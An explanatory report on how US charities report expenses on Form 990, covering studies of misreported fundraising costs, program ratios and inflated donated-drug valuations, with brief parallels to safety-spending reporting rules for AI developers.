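# What charity disclosure rules reveal and hide, and what they teach about reporting rules for AI developers

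## What US charities must report and who checks it

Most larger tax-exempt organisations in the United States file Form 990 each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. They owe no income tax on most of their revenue, so the form is an information return, used to report what the organisation received, spent and did rather than to calculate tax. Section 6033 of the Internal Revenue Code requires organisations to file, and section 6104 requires the IRS and the filer to let the public see the return. Anyone can therefore look up how much a charity raised, what it paid its director and how it accounts for the money.

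Congress widened that access because it wanted the public to help supervise charities, which compete for donations, according to *Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2002), a review by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Public supervision works only if readers can trust the figures. The same is true of safety reporting by artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and governments now deciding what those companies should report can draw on decades of experience with charities.

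### Who files, and who does not

Which return a charity files depends mainly on its size. The thresholds below come from the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), and the counts come from its *Fiscal Year Return Projections for the United States* (2025). Gross receipts are the total amount a charity received during the year, before subtracting any costs.

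| Return | Who files it | Projected returns, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form 990-N, an electronic postcard | Gross receipts normally $50,000 or less | 718,600 |
| Form 990-EZ, a short form | Gross receipts under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 | 221,400 |
| Form 990, the full form | Gross receipts of $200,000 or more, or assets of $500,000 or more | 368,500 |
| Form 990-PF | Private foundations of any size | 128,200 |

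Only a minority of tax-exempt organisations file the full form. The IRS's *Data Book, 2025* (2026) lists about 1.9 million organisations recognised under section 501(c) of the tax code, the main section on exempt bodies, and 1.6 million of those are charities under section 501(c)(3). The number of full forms filed is about a fifth of the 1.9 million total.

Some organizations need not file, however large they are. These include churches, associations of churches, church auxiliaries such as youth groups and mission societies, church-affiliated schools below college level, and government bodies.

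Each legal entity files its own return, and the IRS bars it from including another entity's figures, apart from group returns and a few other exceptions. A charity that works through three exempt corporations therefore appears in three separate returns, which a reader has to combine. A subsidiary that is an ordinary taxable company does not file a Form 990.

### What the full form contains

Every filer of the full form completes twelve parts. The revenue part separates gifts and government grants from fees for services, investment income and other receipts. A balance sheet lists the organisation's assets and debts. In a short narrative section, the organisation describes its main programs and what they achieved, and the IRS gives it wide discretion over what to write.

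A charity reports its expenses in a grid. The rows are kinds of cost, such as salaries, rent and travel, and the columns show how much of each went to programs, management and fundraising. This division is called the functional expense split. Some costs fit in only one column, such as a grant to another charity, which is program spending. But if an employee runs the office, writes to donors and teaches classes, that salary belongs in all three columns, and the charity decides the proportions.

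The section on pay lists officers, directors, trustees and key employees by name, along with the five highest-paid other employees above a set threshold, and gives the amount each was paid. The governance section includes the number of independent board members, but it consists largely of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the organisation has a written conflict-of-interest policy or a policy to protect whistleblowers. Federal tax law does not require most of these policies, and a "yes" does not show whether anyone follows the policy.

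Organisations with particular activities also file special schedules. Hospitals use Schedule H to report community benefit, which is the spending they cite to support their tax exemption. Schedule C covers lobbying, and Schedule L covers dealings with insiders. Schedule M covers gifts in kind, which are donated goods that someone has to value in dollars. Schedule R lists related organisations, which are legally separate bodies that control the filer, are controlled by it or are under the same control. Almost all of this is public. The main exception is Schedule B, which lists large contributors, because charities and the IRS can withhold the donors' identities.

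### The program ratio, and how to improve it without doing anything

Many readers reduce the expense grid to one number. The program ratio is program spending divided by total spending, and people widely take it as a measure of efficiency:

- Total spending of $1,000,000 = $800,000 on programs + $120,000 on management + $80,000 on fundraising.
- Program ratio = $800,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 80%.

GAO put the average at 87% for the years 1994 to 1998. If the charity in the example reclassifies $50,000 of its director's salary from management to programs, its ratio rises to 85%, but it provides no more help than before. This is window-dressing, which means making a reported figure look better without changing what it is meant to measure. It doesn't necessarily break a rule, because the director may well spend some time on programs, and a careful accountant might defend either version.

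An accurate ratio can also mislead. A charity saving for a new building may report no program spending until construction starts, GAO noted, and no spending figure shows how well an organisation achieves its purpose. GAO also reported that the IRS had caught charities understating their fundraising costs, but nobody had measured how accurate the expense figures were overall.

### Who reads it

Congress intended the disclosures for donors, and the IRS warns filers that some members of the public use the form as their main or only source of information about an organisation. Most donors, though, probably get the figures through rating bodies such as Charity Navigator, CharityWatch and Candid. The accounting professor Sarah Webber writes in *Nonprofit fraud isn’t surging. Enforcement is* (2026) that many such groups treat a low share of overhead, roughly the reverse of a high program ratio,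 as a sign of quality. She argues that the pressure to keep overhead down can lead charities to neglect fraud prevention, since the people and systems that catch theft count as overhead. If she is right, publishing the figure has changed how charities behave and made some of them easier to steal from.

Journalists use the forms to investigate individual charities. State officials use them too, and a charity can often send its Form 990 to a state instead of a separate report. Researchers use the forms in bulk. By the time of GAO's review, the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, was turning all of charities' Forms 990 into data under a contract with the IRS.

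### A filing is not an audit

An officer signs Form 990 under penalty of perjury, but the signature does not mean that an outsider has looked at the books. In an audit, an independent accountant tests a sample of transactions, confirms balances with banks and other outside parties, and gives an opinion on whether the financial statements are free of errors large enough to matter. Some charities get audits because federal agencies or private funders require them, but many small charities are never audited. Filers state on Form 990 whether an independent accountant audited their financial statements.

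Audited statements also often combine a parent and the bodies it controls, while the tax return covers only one legal entity. The auditor checks whether a charity divided its shared costs on a reasonable and consistent basis, but two charities can use different methods, both pass, and report different ratios for the same work.

In everyday speech "audit" also means an IRS examination, in which the tax agency itself reviews a return. Such examinations are rare.

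### Who enforces the rules

State attorneys general are mainly responsible for policing charities, but they have few staff to do it. Webber cites a 2016 survey that found about 355 people monitoring charities across 48 states and territories. Most offices had fewer than ten full-time staff for this work, and about a third of states had none.

GAO found that the IRS examined 0.64% of charities' Forms 990 in 1996, 0.73% in 1998 and 1999, and 0.43% in 2001. Over those five years the IRS lost about 15% of its staff for exempt organisations while charities filed 25% more returns.

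The latest rate is lower still. In fiscal 2025 the IRS examined 889 returns on Forms 990, 990-EZ and 990-N, about 0.07% of the roughly 1.3 million it expected that year. Excluding Form 990-N, an electronic postcard with almost nothing to examine, the rate is about 0.15%. These rates are not directly comparable with GAO's, because GAO counted only charities and the newer figures cover every kind of exempt organisation. But even if all 889 examinations had been of full Forms 990, the rate would be only 0.24%.

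The number of examinations rose by a third from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025, which a law firm's post, Fox Rothschild's *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026), presents as a surge. But the number had fallen in most years since 2016, and the firm's percentages, multiplied together, put the 2025 count at about a third of the 2016 level. The firm attributes the rise to the current administration's interest in tax-exempt groups. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's official watchdog, attributes it to newly hired examiners closing more cases. But TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026) reports that 723 employees, about 32% of the division's workforce, have since left through separation programs that began in January 2025. They still counted as staff during fiscal 2025, so their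 absence will show only in later years' figures.

The IRS is much stricter about whether an organisation files than about what it files. An organisation that files late may owe a penalty for each day of delay, and one that fails to file for three years in a row automatically loses its exemption. TIGTA reports 56,932 of these automatic revocations in fiscal 2025, compared with 44 that resulted from examinations. Many of the organisations that failed to file had presumably stopped operating, so the two figures do not measure the same kind of misconduct. Still, a charity that files a flattering return on time is unlikely to be examined, whereas it would almost certainly lose its status if it stopped filing.

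Unlike charities, wage earners are checked mainly by computers that compare their tax returns with their employers' statements of what they were paid. The IRS calls such third-party forms "independent information" in *Compliance presence*, and it closed 987,460 cases in fiscal 2025 through the program that matches them to tax returns. It also examines a small share of individual income tax returns, 0.36% for tax years 2015 to 2023.

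An independent record of a reported fact is one kept by someone other than the reporting body, such as a payroll filing or a supplier's bill. Independent records exist for some lines of Form 990. For example, state records may show the fee a charity paid a professional fundraiser, and journalists at the *Chronicle of Philanthropy* used such records in 2000 to identify charities that had reported no fundraising costs. But nobody outside a charity records how much of its director's week went to programs.

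### The same problem in AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples, though each law that regulates such companies sets its own threshold. Developers use compute, the computing work done by AI chips, to train new models, run experiments and serve customers. People measure compute in operations, chip-hours or dollars. Capabilities work is research and training that makes models more capable. Safety research aims to make models behave as intended, detect when they do not, and prevent people from using them to cause harm. The two overlap because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell.

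Legislators, investors and the public bear some of the risk from AI models but cannot see inside the companies that develop them. Many of them would like to know a developer's safety share, the part of its research compute, money or staff that goes to safety. They want figures because any developer can easily say that it takes safety seriously, but the chips and researchers it assigns to safety are not available for other work. Some governments have begun to require reports on safety practices. But a safety share has the same weakness as a program ratio, because the organisation that benefits from a high number also decides what counts towards it. The question for both charities and AI developers is therefore which reported figures are true, arrive early enough to be useful, and can be compared across organisations.

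## The split between programs, management and fundraising

The expense grid has up to 26 rows, according to Nonprofit Quarterly, a magazine for the sector, and the IRS's *Form 990* (2022) requires every charity to divide each one among programs, management and fundraising. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The charity places costs that serve only one function. A professional fundraiser's fee goes under fundraising, for example, and most accounting and legal fees go under management.
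2. It chooses a method for dividing each shared cost. It might divide a salary by hours worked, for instance, or rent by floor space.
3. It applies those methods and adds up the columns, and readers calculate the program ratio from the totals.

The reported split depends mostly on how a charity divides its expenses among the three categories. GAO found that grants and direct help to individuals, which can only be program costs, made up about 10% of the program spending that charities reported for 1994 to 1998. The other 90% was for expenses such as salaries, supplies and travel, which a charity can assign to any category. Neither the IRS nor the accounting profession's standard-setters prescribe a method for dividing these expenses, and charities do not have to report their method on the form. GAO therefore judged the expense data inadequate for public oversight and warned especially against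 using them to compare charities.

Pay is the largest of these shared costs, and few charities measure how staff spend their time. The Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project, a five-year study, analysed more than 250,000 Forms 990, surveyed about 1,500 nonprofits and examined nine in depth. *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits*, by Wing, Pollak and colleagues, reported that barely a third of the surveyed organisations tracked staff time by function in each pay period. Only one of the nine used timesheets to divide its costs, and its fundraiser charged the hours spent writing grant proposals to the program that the grant paid for. The other eight assigned most employees entirely to one category and asked the rest to estimate at the end of the year how they had spent their time. Those estimates tended to produce low figures for management and especially for fundraising.

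### When a mailing counts as education

Some activities serve two functions at once. A health charity might send out a letter that describes the warning signs of a stroke and also asks for money. Accountants call the expense of such a letter a joint cost, and since 1998 a rule from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has governed when a charity may count part of it as program spending. The mailing has to pass three tests:

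- **Purpose:** it helps to carry out a program or a management task, as well as raising money.
- **Audience:** the charity chose the recipients for some reason beyond their likelihood of giving.
- **Content:** the text supports the program or management task.

To meet these tests, the letter must also include a call for readers to get involved in the cause, whether or not they donate. If it fails any test, its whole cost counts as fundraising.

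A charity that passes still has to decide how much of the cost to count as program spending. GAO gave the example of a charity that pays an outside firm $1 million to write and send a letter of 100 lines, of which 90 are educational and 10 ask for money. If the charity divides the cost by lines, it reports $900,000 of program spending. But if $750,000 of the fee paid for the list of likely donors, the charity could count that part as fundraising, leaving at most $250,000 for programs. GAO thought the line count might be inappropriate here, but no rule prohibited it. Two charities could therefore report program spending that differs by $650,000 for the same letter.

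### One telemarketing campaign, three program ratios

Telemarketing is a cleaner test because the rules on it are stricter and someone else keeps a record. A telemarketing firm usually collects the donations, keeps its fee and passes on the rest. The IRS requires the charity to report the full amount as donations and the fee as a fundraising cost.

*Misreporting Fundraising*, a working paper by the accounting researchers Keating, Parsons and Roberts (2006), shows how much difference following that rule makes. The paper's imaginary charity collects $100,000 in a year. It spends $60,000 on programs, $10,000 on management and $20,000 on fundraising, and saves the rest, so its program ratio is 67%. It then hires a telemarketer, who raises $25,000, keeps $18,750 and hands over the remaining $6,250, which the charity spends on programs.

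| How the charity records the fee | Programs | Management | Fundraising | Total spending | Program ratio | Fundraising cost as a share of donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full, as the rules require | $66,250 | $10,000 | $38,750 | $115,000 | 58% | 31% |
| Netted off, so that only the $6,250 appears as donations | $66,250 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $96,250 | 69% | 19% |
| In full, but with half moved to programs | $75,625 | $10,000 | $29,375 | $115,000 | 66% | 24% |

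Reporting the campaign honestly lowers the ratio from 67% to 58%. Subtracting the fee from the donations, instead of reporting it as an expense, raises the ratio to 69%, so the charity looks more efficient than if it had never hired the telemarketer.

Netting breaks the reporting rules. Moving half the fee to programs might be legitimate if the calls also served a program and passed the joint-cost tests. But only 23% of the organisations the researchers sampled said they used the joint-cost rules, and the researchers suspected that some managers moved costs with little regard for the rules.

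To find out how often charities did either, Keating and colleagues used reports that many states require telemarketers to file, showing how much each campaign raised and how much the charity received. No official process compared these reports with Form 990. The researchers collected them from eight states for 1995 to 2004, covering 20,203 campaigns for 4,248 nonprofits. The reports gave the nonprofits' names but not their tax numbers, so research assistants had to look up each nonprofit. The final sample had 4,063 firm-years (one organisation's figures for one year) from 1,382 organisations.

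They counted a return as netted if it showed no fundraising costs, or if it showed less in donations than the telemarketers alone had raised. Among the remaining returns, they looked for those with total fundraising costs lower than the telemarketers' fees, which meant the charity had put some of the fees in another column.

In 16% of returns, the charity reported no fundraising costs, although a telemarketer had reported charging it a fee. In another 20%, the charity appeared to understate its costs. The same cases can be grouped by method. In about 27% of returns, the charity seems to have subtracted the fee from the donations it reported, and in 9% it seems to have moved part of the fee to another expense category.

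These figures could be too low, because a large charity with enough other donations would pass the first test even if it netted every campaign. They could also be too high, because a July-to-June campaign falls across two calendar-year returns. To allow for that, the researchers compared one year of campaigns with the charity's total donations and costs over three years. Even then, 14% of the sample failed the first test and 4% the second. That 18% is a reasonable minimum for this group, but the group is unusual. It includes many police and firefighter support organisations, and the researchers could match only 43% of the original firm-years to financial data.

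Netting may also have kept some organisations from filing at all. The researchers found no Form 990 for 1,024 firm-years in which telemarketers had raised at least $25,000, the filing threshold at the time. An organisation that counted only what reached its bank account could have believed, or claimed, that it was too small to file.

### Charities that report no fundraising costs

Most charities' returns can't be checked against a telemarketer's report, but many look doubtful anyway. GAO found that 64% of charities that received public donations between 1994 and 1998 reported zero fundraising costs or left the line blank. The figure was still 35% after GAO allowed for charities that had reported the costs of special events, such as dinners.

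Small charities that rely on volunteers may well spend nothing on fundraising, so the Overhead Cost Project looked at nonprofits with at least $50,000 in private contributions in 2000. Of those, 37% reported no fundraising or special-event costs, according to The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising*. Even among those that raised $5 million or more, over 18% reported none. CFO (2007), a magazine for finance executives, gave the example of RBC Ministries, a religious nonprofit in Michigan that raised more than $29 million in 2004 and reported no fundraising costs.

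Even a large charity can correctly report zero fundraising expenses if a related organisation pays for its fundraising, as Allen, Corradino and McAllister (2024) point out in *Financially supported nonprofits and IRS Form 990 expense reporting*. Researchers who treat every zero as false will therefore overcount false reports.

Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman (2006), in *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations*, examined whether charities that reported no fundraising costs really had none. Michelle Yetman described in an interview (Byrne, 2024, *Thought Leadership At UC-Davis Graduate School Of Management*) how they searched these charities' websites for signs of fundraising. For some charities they also obtained audited financial statements, which often showed fundraising costs that were missing from the Form 990. A website that asks for donations is weak evidence of misreporting, because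 it may cost almost nothing to run. A discrepancy between a charity's audited statements and its Form 990 is much stronger evidence.

Audited statements can contain the same mistake, though. One of the nine charities that Wing and colleagues studied had a part-time employee who only raised money, and it also mailed appeals, yet it reported zero fundraising expenses in both its audited statements and its Form 990. Another charity reported more than $500,000 of fundraising expenses in its audited statements, but a tax specialist at the accounting firm that audited it prepared a Form 990 that showed none. Nobody at the charity had noticed when the researchers asked about it almost a year later.

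### Error or intent

Keating and colleagues attributed much of the misreporting they found to weak accounting skill. The organisations that netted their fees had median assets of about $255,000, compared with $3.5 million for those that reported in full. About 71% of the first group appeared to have audits, compared with 97% of the second. In the part of the sample with more detailed data, about half of the organisations that netted their fees used accrual accounting, compared with 92% of those that reported in full. Accrual accounting is the standard method, and it records income and costs when they arise instead of when cash moves.

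The researchers also tested whether charities were netting fees to hide expensive campaigns. If so, the charities whose telemarketers kept the largest share of donations should have done it most, but the researchers found no such link. The test is fair but not decisive, because a manager who wants a better ratio gains by hiding any large fee.

Krishnan and colleagues estimated how closely a charity's donations and its managers' pay followed its reported expenses, and found more misreporting where managers had more to gain. This suggests that the misreporting was deliberate, although a correlation across many charities cannot show what any one manager knew.

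Their results also differ on the role of accountants. Krishnan and colleagues found less misreporting among charities that used an outside accountant. Keating and colleagues found no difference between charities that paid accounting fees and those that did not, but a large difference between audited and unaudited ones. Some accountants may have caused misreporting. *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (Gregory and Howard, 2009) cites a 2000 *Chronicle of Philanthropy* survey in which a majority of nonprofits said their accountants had advised them to enter zero for fundraising.

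Most likely, small organisations often get the form wrong, and the errors persist because they make the charity look better. A board would soon notice a mistake that made its charity look wasteful, but probably not one that raised its ratio from 58% to 69%.

### Ratios that stay too steady

Ignorance is a less convincing explanation when a charity is large and has a finance department. Ling and Roberts (2024) studied such charities in *Identical ratios*. They looked for nonprofits whose program ratio barely changed from one year to the next even though their total spending changed by at least 5%.

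A ratio should normally change when spending does, because costs do not all grow at the same rate. In one of the researchers' examples, a charity has a program ratio of 73%, and its staff spend 86% of their time on programs. Its wage bill then rises from $70 to $80, which adds $8.60 to program spending. If total spending was $100, it is now $110, and program spending has risen from $73 to $81.60, for a ratio of 74.2%. To keep reporting 73%, the charity has to classify about $1.30 of program spending as overhead.

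Ling and Roberts suggest that a charity might hide an improvement in its ratio because a higher ratio this year leads donors and boards to expect the same next year. A federal agency might also conclude that the charity needs a smaller allowance for administration in its next grant.

In a study of 17,451 yearly returns from about 4,000 mostly large nonprofits between 2003 and 2015, the ratio changed by less than half a percentage point in 23% of cases. This happened more often where donations or executive pay had previously followed the ratio, where the nonprofit received government grants, and where state regulation was stricter.

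The researchers found further evidence in the rows of the grid. When a nonprofit's overall ratio stayed the same, they checked which rows it had divided differently from the year before, and compared this with years when its ratio moved. Most of the nonprofits changed several rows at once, favouring employee benefits, payroll taxes, office expenses and travel, where managers have a lot of discretion. They seldom changed the split of accounting and legal fees, which the instructions assign mostly to management. The few that changed just one row favoured "other expenses", a mixed category that outsiders can hardly check.

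A steady ratio is a warning sign but not proof, because a charity that uses the same percentages every year out of habit may report one without trying to. The researchers found no link with incentives among nonprofits that had reported an identical ratio only once, which suggests that many of those cases were due to chance. Their measures of how donations and pay respond to the ratio are also imprecise, because they rest on eight yearly changes per nonprofit. Of the 2,180 nonprofits that ever reported an identical ratio, 454 did so in three or more years, and those would be the sensible place for an auditor to start.

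*The Effects of Governance on the Accuracy of Charitable Expenses* links stronger oversight by regulators, boards and auditors to more accurate program figures. But Ling and Roberts suspect that regulators had learned to question zero fundraising costs and did not yet know to look for unchanging ratios. If so, strict states may have discouraged the cruder method without reducing use of the subtler one.

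Accounting standards have required nonprofits to include a similar expense grid in their financial statements for fiscal years beginning after mid-December 2017. Auditors now have to consider the split when they audit a charity. The researchers warn that the rule may also draw more attention to the ratio, giving charities more reason to manage it.

### Penalties and boards

The IRS can fine a charity for filing an inaccurate return. The maximum fine was $50,000 when Gregory and Howard wrote, but they report that the IRS rarely imposed one unless the charity had deliberately failed to file. Researchers have run experiments on what penalties might achieve.

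Chan and Zhang (2021), in *Understanding and Deterring Misreporting in Nonprofits*, tested whether it is better to penalise the organisation or the manager. UT Austin News' *Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance* describes the set-up. People on an online work platform chose between a job as a nonprofit manager and another job that raised no money for charity. The nonprofit job paid more than the alternative for some people and less for others. Each manager picked a real charity, privately received a program ratio, and reported either that figure or a higher one to other participants, who played donors. The donors could trust the reported ratios or consider only audited ones.

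Without penalties, managers in the low-paid and high-paid jobs misreported about equally, but for different reasons. People who had accepted lower pay cared more about the mission and felt that their sacrifice entitled them to misreport for its sake. Most who took the higher-paid job did so for the money. Penalising the organisation therefore worked better in the low-paid group, and penalising the manager worked better in the high-paid group.

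*Cheating for the Cause* (Hobson, Sommerfeldt and Wang, 2018) found that people were less likely to misreport for a social mission when their own pay depended on performance. Its evidence includes a field experiment at a conference hosted by a real charity, where misreporting brought the charity more donations. The finding is hard to reconcile with Krishnan and colleagues' finding that charities misreport more when managers' pay follows the ratio. The results may differ because an experiment can isolate the wish to help a cause, while a real manager may want both a raise and a thriving charity. The experiments show that well-meaning people misreport too, but they are a poor guide to how large a penalty would deter a charity's director.

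A board of directors is supposed to catch such problems before a regulator does. In an experiment with 189 nonprofit directors, Chen's *Director Monitoring of Expense Misreporting in Nonprofit Organizations* (2016) found that clearer disclosure of expenses made directors less willing to accept a manager's misreporting. But directors also have to help raise money, and Chen argues in the University of Ottawa's *Getting to the bottom of financial disclosure issues in the not-for-profit sector* that they sometimes relax their monitoring to help managers impress donors. In the experiment, they monitored less when the charity's results were poor, if they knew that poor results would put donors off and believed that donors were weighing results as well as finances. Reformers often propose persuading donors to look beyond the ratio, but at a struggling charity this may make the board less strict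 about the accounts.

### Whether donors respond to the ratio

Charities have more reason to manage their program ratio if donors respond to it. Ling and Roberts cite about a dozen studies in which charities with higher program ratios received more donations, but they call the evidence on changes in the ratio mixed. In their own sample, a rise of one percentage point in the ratio went with a 0.2% rise in donations at the median nonprofit. The average was 6.1%, so a minority of nonprofits with much larger increases account for most of it. Well-run charities may also have both high ratios and good fundraisers, so the ratio itself may not be what attracts donors.

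Experiments avoid that problem because the researcher sets the ratio. In *How High Is Too High?*, participants saw a charity with overhead of 5%, 20%, 35% or 50%. Donations to human service charities fell substantially once overhead reached 35%. This suggests that donors tolerate moderate overhead but give less when it is high, a weaker reaction than many charities seem to fear. *Breaking the nonprofit starvation cycle?* also found that donors were averse to high overhead. It tested two strategies for overcoming that aversion, and the results suggest that charities with high overhead can still raise donations significantly.

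Donors also care who pays for the overhead. QOSHE's *The Overhead-Free Strategy That Tripled Donations* describes an experiment with 40,000 donors in which a promise that none of their money would go to overhead nearly tripled donations compared with a standard appeal. In another comparison, 71% of people chose a charity when someone else had already covered its overhead, and 49% chose it when they would have to pay for it themselves. Such promises do not make a charity cheaper to run. Gregory and Howard cite Smile Train, a charity that treats children with cleft lips and palates. It told donors that 100% of their gifts would go to programs. According to the fine print, money from its founding supporters covered the other costs.

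Rating bodies add to the pressure. When Ling and Roberts wrote, Charity Navigator gave charities more points for raising the ratio up to about 85%, and CharityWatch gave an A to those between 80% and 89%. The researchers checked whether ratios bunched at these cut-offs and instead found a cluster at 82%.

### The cost to charities that report honestly

A charity that reports its overhead accurately competes with charities that don't. Gregory and Howard, consultants at the nonprofit advisory firm Bridgespan, argue that this produces a "starvation cycle". Funders expect unrealistically low overhead, and charities respond by spending too little on overhead and reporting even less. Funders see the low figures, conclude that their expectations were reasonable, and then expect even lower overhead.

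Four national youth charities studied by Bridgespan reported overhead of 13% to 22%, but their actual overhead was 17% to 35%. None of their government contracts allowed more than 15% for indirect costs. Another Bridgespan client found that administering one government grant took about 31% of the grant's value, although the funder had specified 13%. At a network of youth programs, staff spent a quarter of their time collecting data by hand because the organisation had no adequate computer system. A charity in that position will struggle to show funders whether its programs work.

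The four charities make the mechanism believable but are too few to show how common it is. A 2024 study by Kim, Charbonneau and Sowa, also titled *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, tried to measure underreporting more widely. Managers are unlikely to admit to it, so the researchers asked them to give only the sum of their answers to several questions. Comparing totals from different groups let the researchers estimate the average answer to the sensitive question without learning any individual's answer. They concluded that managers may understate overhead by about 10 percentage points, with a range of 7 to 16. A separate experiment showed that nonprofit leaders distrusted reports of low overhead. Honest charities may therefore lose funding if their overhead is high and be doubted if it is low.

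Lecy and Searing (2014), in *Anatomy of the Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, looked for the starvation cycle in charities' tax returns. After adjusting for charities' size and type, they found that average reported overhead fell from 20.9% of spending in 1985 to 18.3% in 2007. Management costs fell from 19.1% to 15.3%, while fundraising costs rose from 1.8% to 3%. Overhead fell in every part of the sector they examined, and it also fell between 1998 and 2003 in a second dataset covering nearly all filers.

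The reported figures do not show how much of the fall was real, because a charity reports the same drop in overhead whether it cuts its accounting staff or relabels them as program staff. The grid's row totals help a little, since moving a salary from one column to another does not change the total for salaries. Wages for ordinary staff and professional fees both shrank as a share of all spending, while executives' pay grew, so something besides relabelling was going on. But the totals do not show whether the missing wages had paid for bookkeepers or social workers, and some charities may have given more of their staff executive titles.

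Lecy and Searing point out that no solid research links low overhead to better or worse performance. Some charities may have cut waste and others things they needed. There is fairly good evidence that donors' expectations push reported overhead down, but the claim that this has starved charities in general rests mostly on case studies.

One of those cases, described by Wing and colleagues, shows how a correct figure can hurt a charity. The organisation relied heavily on donated office space and professional services, which Form 990 leaves out of revenue and expenses but standard accounting rules include. A funder saw overhead of more than 30% on the Form 990 and said it would not renew its grant. In the charity's financial statements, overhead was 12%.

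AI developers have similar discretion when the same researchers and chips serve both safety and capabilities work. A developer could estimate the split at the end of the year and report a respectable safety share without anyone lying outright. Keating and colleagues could check charities' figures against telemarketers' own filings. A cloud provider's bill could similarly confirm how much compute a developer bought, but not how much of it went to safety.

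## How charities valued donated medicines

A charity can divide its costs fairly and still raise its program ratio by putting a high price on donated goods. With medicines, it can choose from a wide range of prices, because the same pill can cost far more in one country than in another. In The NonProfit Times' *Charities Get Cease And Desist From California AG*, the nonprofit consultant Bob Mims gives the example of a pill that might cost $200 in the United States and a nickel overseas. A charity that shipped a million of those pills abroad could report either $200 million or $50,000 of aid, depending on which price it used.

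### One gift, two entries

When a company gives medicine to a charity, the charity records the medicine's value as revenue. When the charity passes the medicine on, it records the same value as program spending. The two entries cancel out, but the charity's program spending has grown by the full value of the medicine, while its management and fundraising costs have stayed the same.

Suppose a charity raises $10 million in cash and spends $6 million on programs and $4 million on management and fundraising. It also receives donated drugs and sends them abroad. The drugs would cost $2 million in the country where patients use them and $70 million in the United States.

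| How the charity values the drugs | Revenue | Programs | Management and fundraising | Program ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million | 60% |
| At the overseas price | $12 million | $8 million | $4 million | 67% |
| At the US price | $80 million | $76 million | $4 million | 95% |

The charity does the same work in every row and spends 60 cents of each cash dollar on programs. Yet a donor who reads that 95% goes to programs would probably expect $95 of a $100 gift to be spent on them. Valuing the medicines at the overseas price reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it, because pills cannot be used to pay for postage or salaries, so cash donations have to cover all the overhead. Donors need separate cash figures to see how much of their money goes to programs.

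### California's orders

In March 2018 Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general, ordered three charities that raised money in the state to stop making claims of this kind. Food for the Poor, based in Florida, sends aid to Latin America and the Caribbean. Catholic Medical Mission Board (CMMB), in New York, and MAP International, in Georgia, also send donated medicines abroad. Together the three reported almost $2 billion in revenue, much of it in donated goods.

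The charities valued the medicines at US prices, even though the drug companies had barred them from distributing the medicines in the United States, where free supplies could have hurt the companies' sales. Catholic News Service reported examples from the order against Food for the Poor. The charity had valued a donation of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, at $924,671, while the attorney general valued it at less than $5,000 at international prices. The charity had valued a donation of two other drugs at $553,627, and he valued it at less than $46,000. If he was right, the first value was more than 180 times too high and the second about 12 times.

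Becerra also objected that the charities combined cash and goods in the figures they gave donors. Food for the Poor claimed that more than 95% of all donations went directly to programs, and CMMB claimed 97%. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Catholic Medical Mission Board, Inc. v. Bonta* (2025), the attorney general calculated that Food for the Poor had spent only 66% of its cash donations on direct aid in 2013 and 67% in 2015, and that CMMB had spent only 60.5% in 2014. He separately accused Food for the Poor of wrongly using the joint-cost rules to classify $23 million as program spending over four years.

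He imposed penalties of $1,088,000 on Food for the Poor, $409,575 on CMMB and $158,725 on MAP International, and tried to revoke Food for the Poor's registration in the state.

### Drugs that charities bought, or never saw

Becerra also pursued charities whose conduct was harder to defend as an interpretation of the accounting rules. The National Cancer Coalition claimed that almost 98% of its spending went to programs, but he said the share was below 60% when the drugs were valued at international prices. In one year it reported $15.5 million of program spending, of which $15 million was drugs sent abroad. It had advertised a breast cancer project but reported no spending on mammograms, diagnostic tests or direct help with treatment. The charity filed to dissolve a day after he went to court.

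Giving Children Hope created two subsidiaries, which bought drugs from a European wholesaler for $255,000 and donated them to the parent charity. The parent reported the drugs at almost $35 million, according to The NonProfit Times' *California Governor Vetoes GIK Valuation Legislation*. The wholesaler's bill was an independent record of the drugs' cost, which an ordinary donation does not produce. *Update from State Attorneys General* (Fuchs, Henderson and McPherson, 2020) reports that the charity, its directors, officers and accountant paid $410,000 to settle the case in January 2019. The charity also agreed to end its donated-drug program.

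In May 2019 California Attorney General Becerra sued Aid for Starving Children, a charity in northern California. His complaint, *The People of the State of California v. Aid for Starving Children* (2019), covers seven years in which the charity reported $105.2 million in revenue. About $97.4 million of that was donated goods, almost all of them drugs. The charity took in about $7.4 million in cash and spent about $6.2 million of it on overhead, salaries, consultants and fundraising. That left roughly $1.26 million, or 17% of the cash, for feeding children. In its annual report, the charity said 93.7% of donations went to "life-saving programs", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *This California charity promised meals for hungry kids* (2019).

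Many of the drugs were for high cholesterol, dementia or postmenopausal women, and had little to do with hungry children. The attorney general also alleged that Aid for Starving Children had never physically held the drugs and did not know who made them. The company Charity Services International found shipments and sent them overseas in the charity's name for a "procurement fee". World Help, the nonprofit that had passed on three of the shipments, admitted in 2013 that it could not document that it had owned them, and said it would leave them out of its accounts. But Aid for Starving Children allegedly kept them in its Form 990. If every charity in such a chain reports the same drugs, they are counted as aid several times.

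These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, but the IRS had already raised a similar concern. In 2012, after examining the charity's returns for 2006 and 2007, the IRS wrote that the charity had trouble showing it had received the goods it claimed.

### The charities' reply

Food for the Poor, CMMB and MAP International replied that they had followed accounting standards and that independent auditors had confirmed this every year. CMMB described the dispute as a difference of opinion about how to value drugs and said it had followed industry practice.

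Accounting standards support the charities more than the simvastatin example might suggest. Charities must record donated goods at fair value, which is the price the goods would fetch in an orderly sale in their principal market or, if they have none, in the most advantageous one. That price reflects what buyers in general would pay, regardless of what a particular owner can do with the goods. The charities took the United States to be the principal market for these drugs and reasoned that a manufacturer's ban on selling them there did not change their market price.

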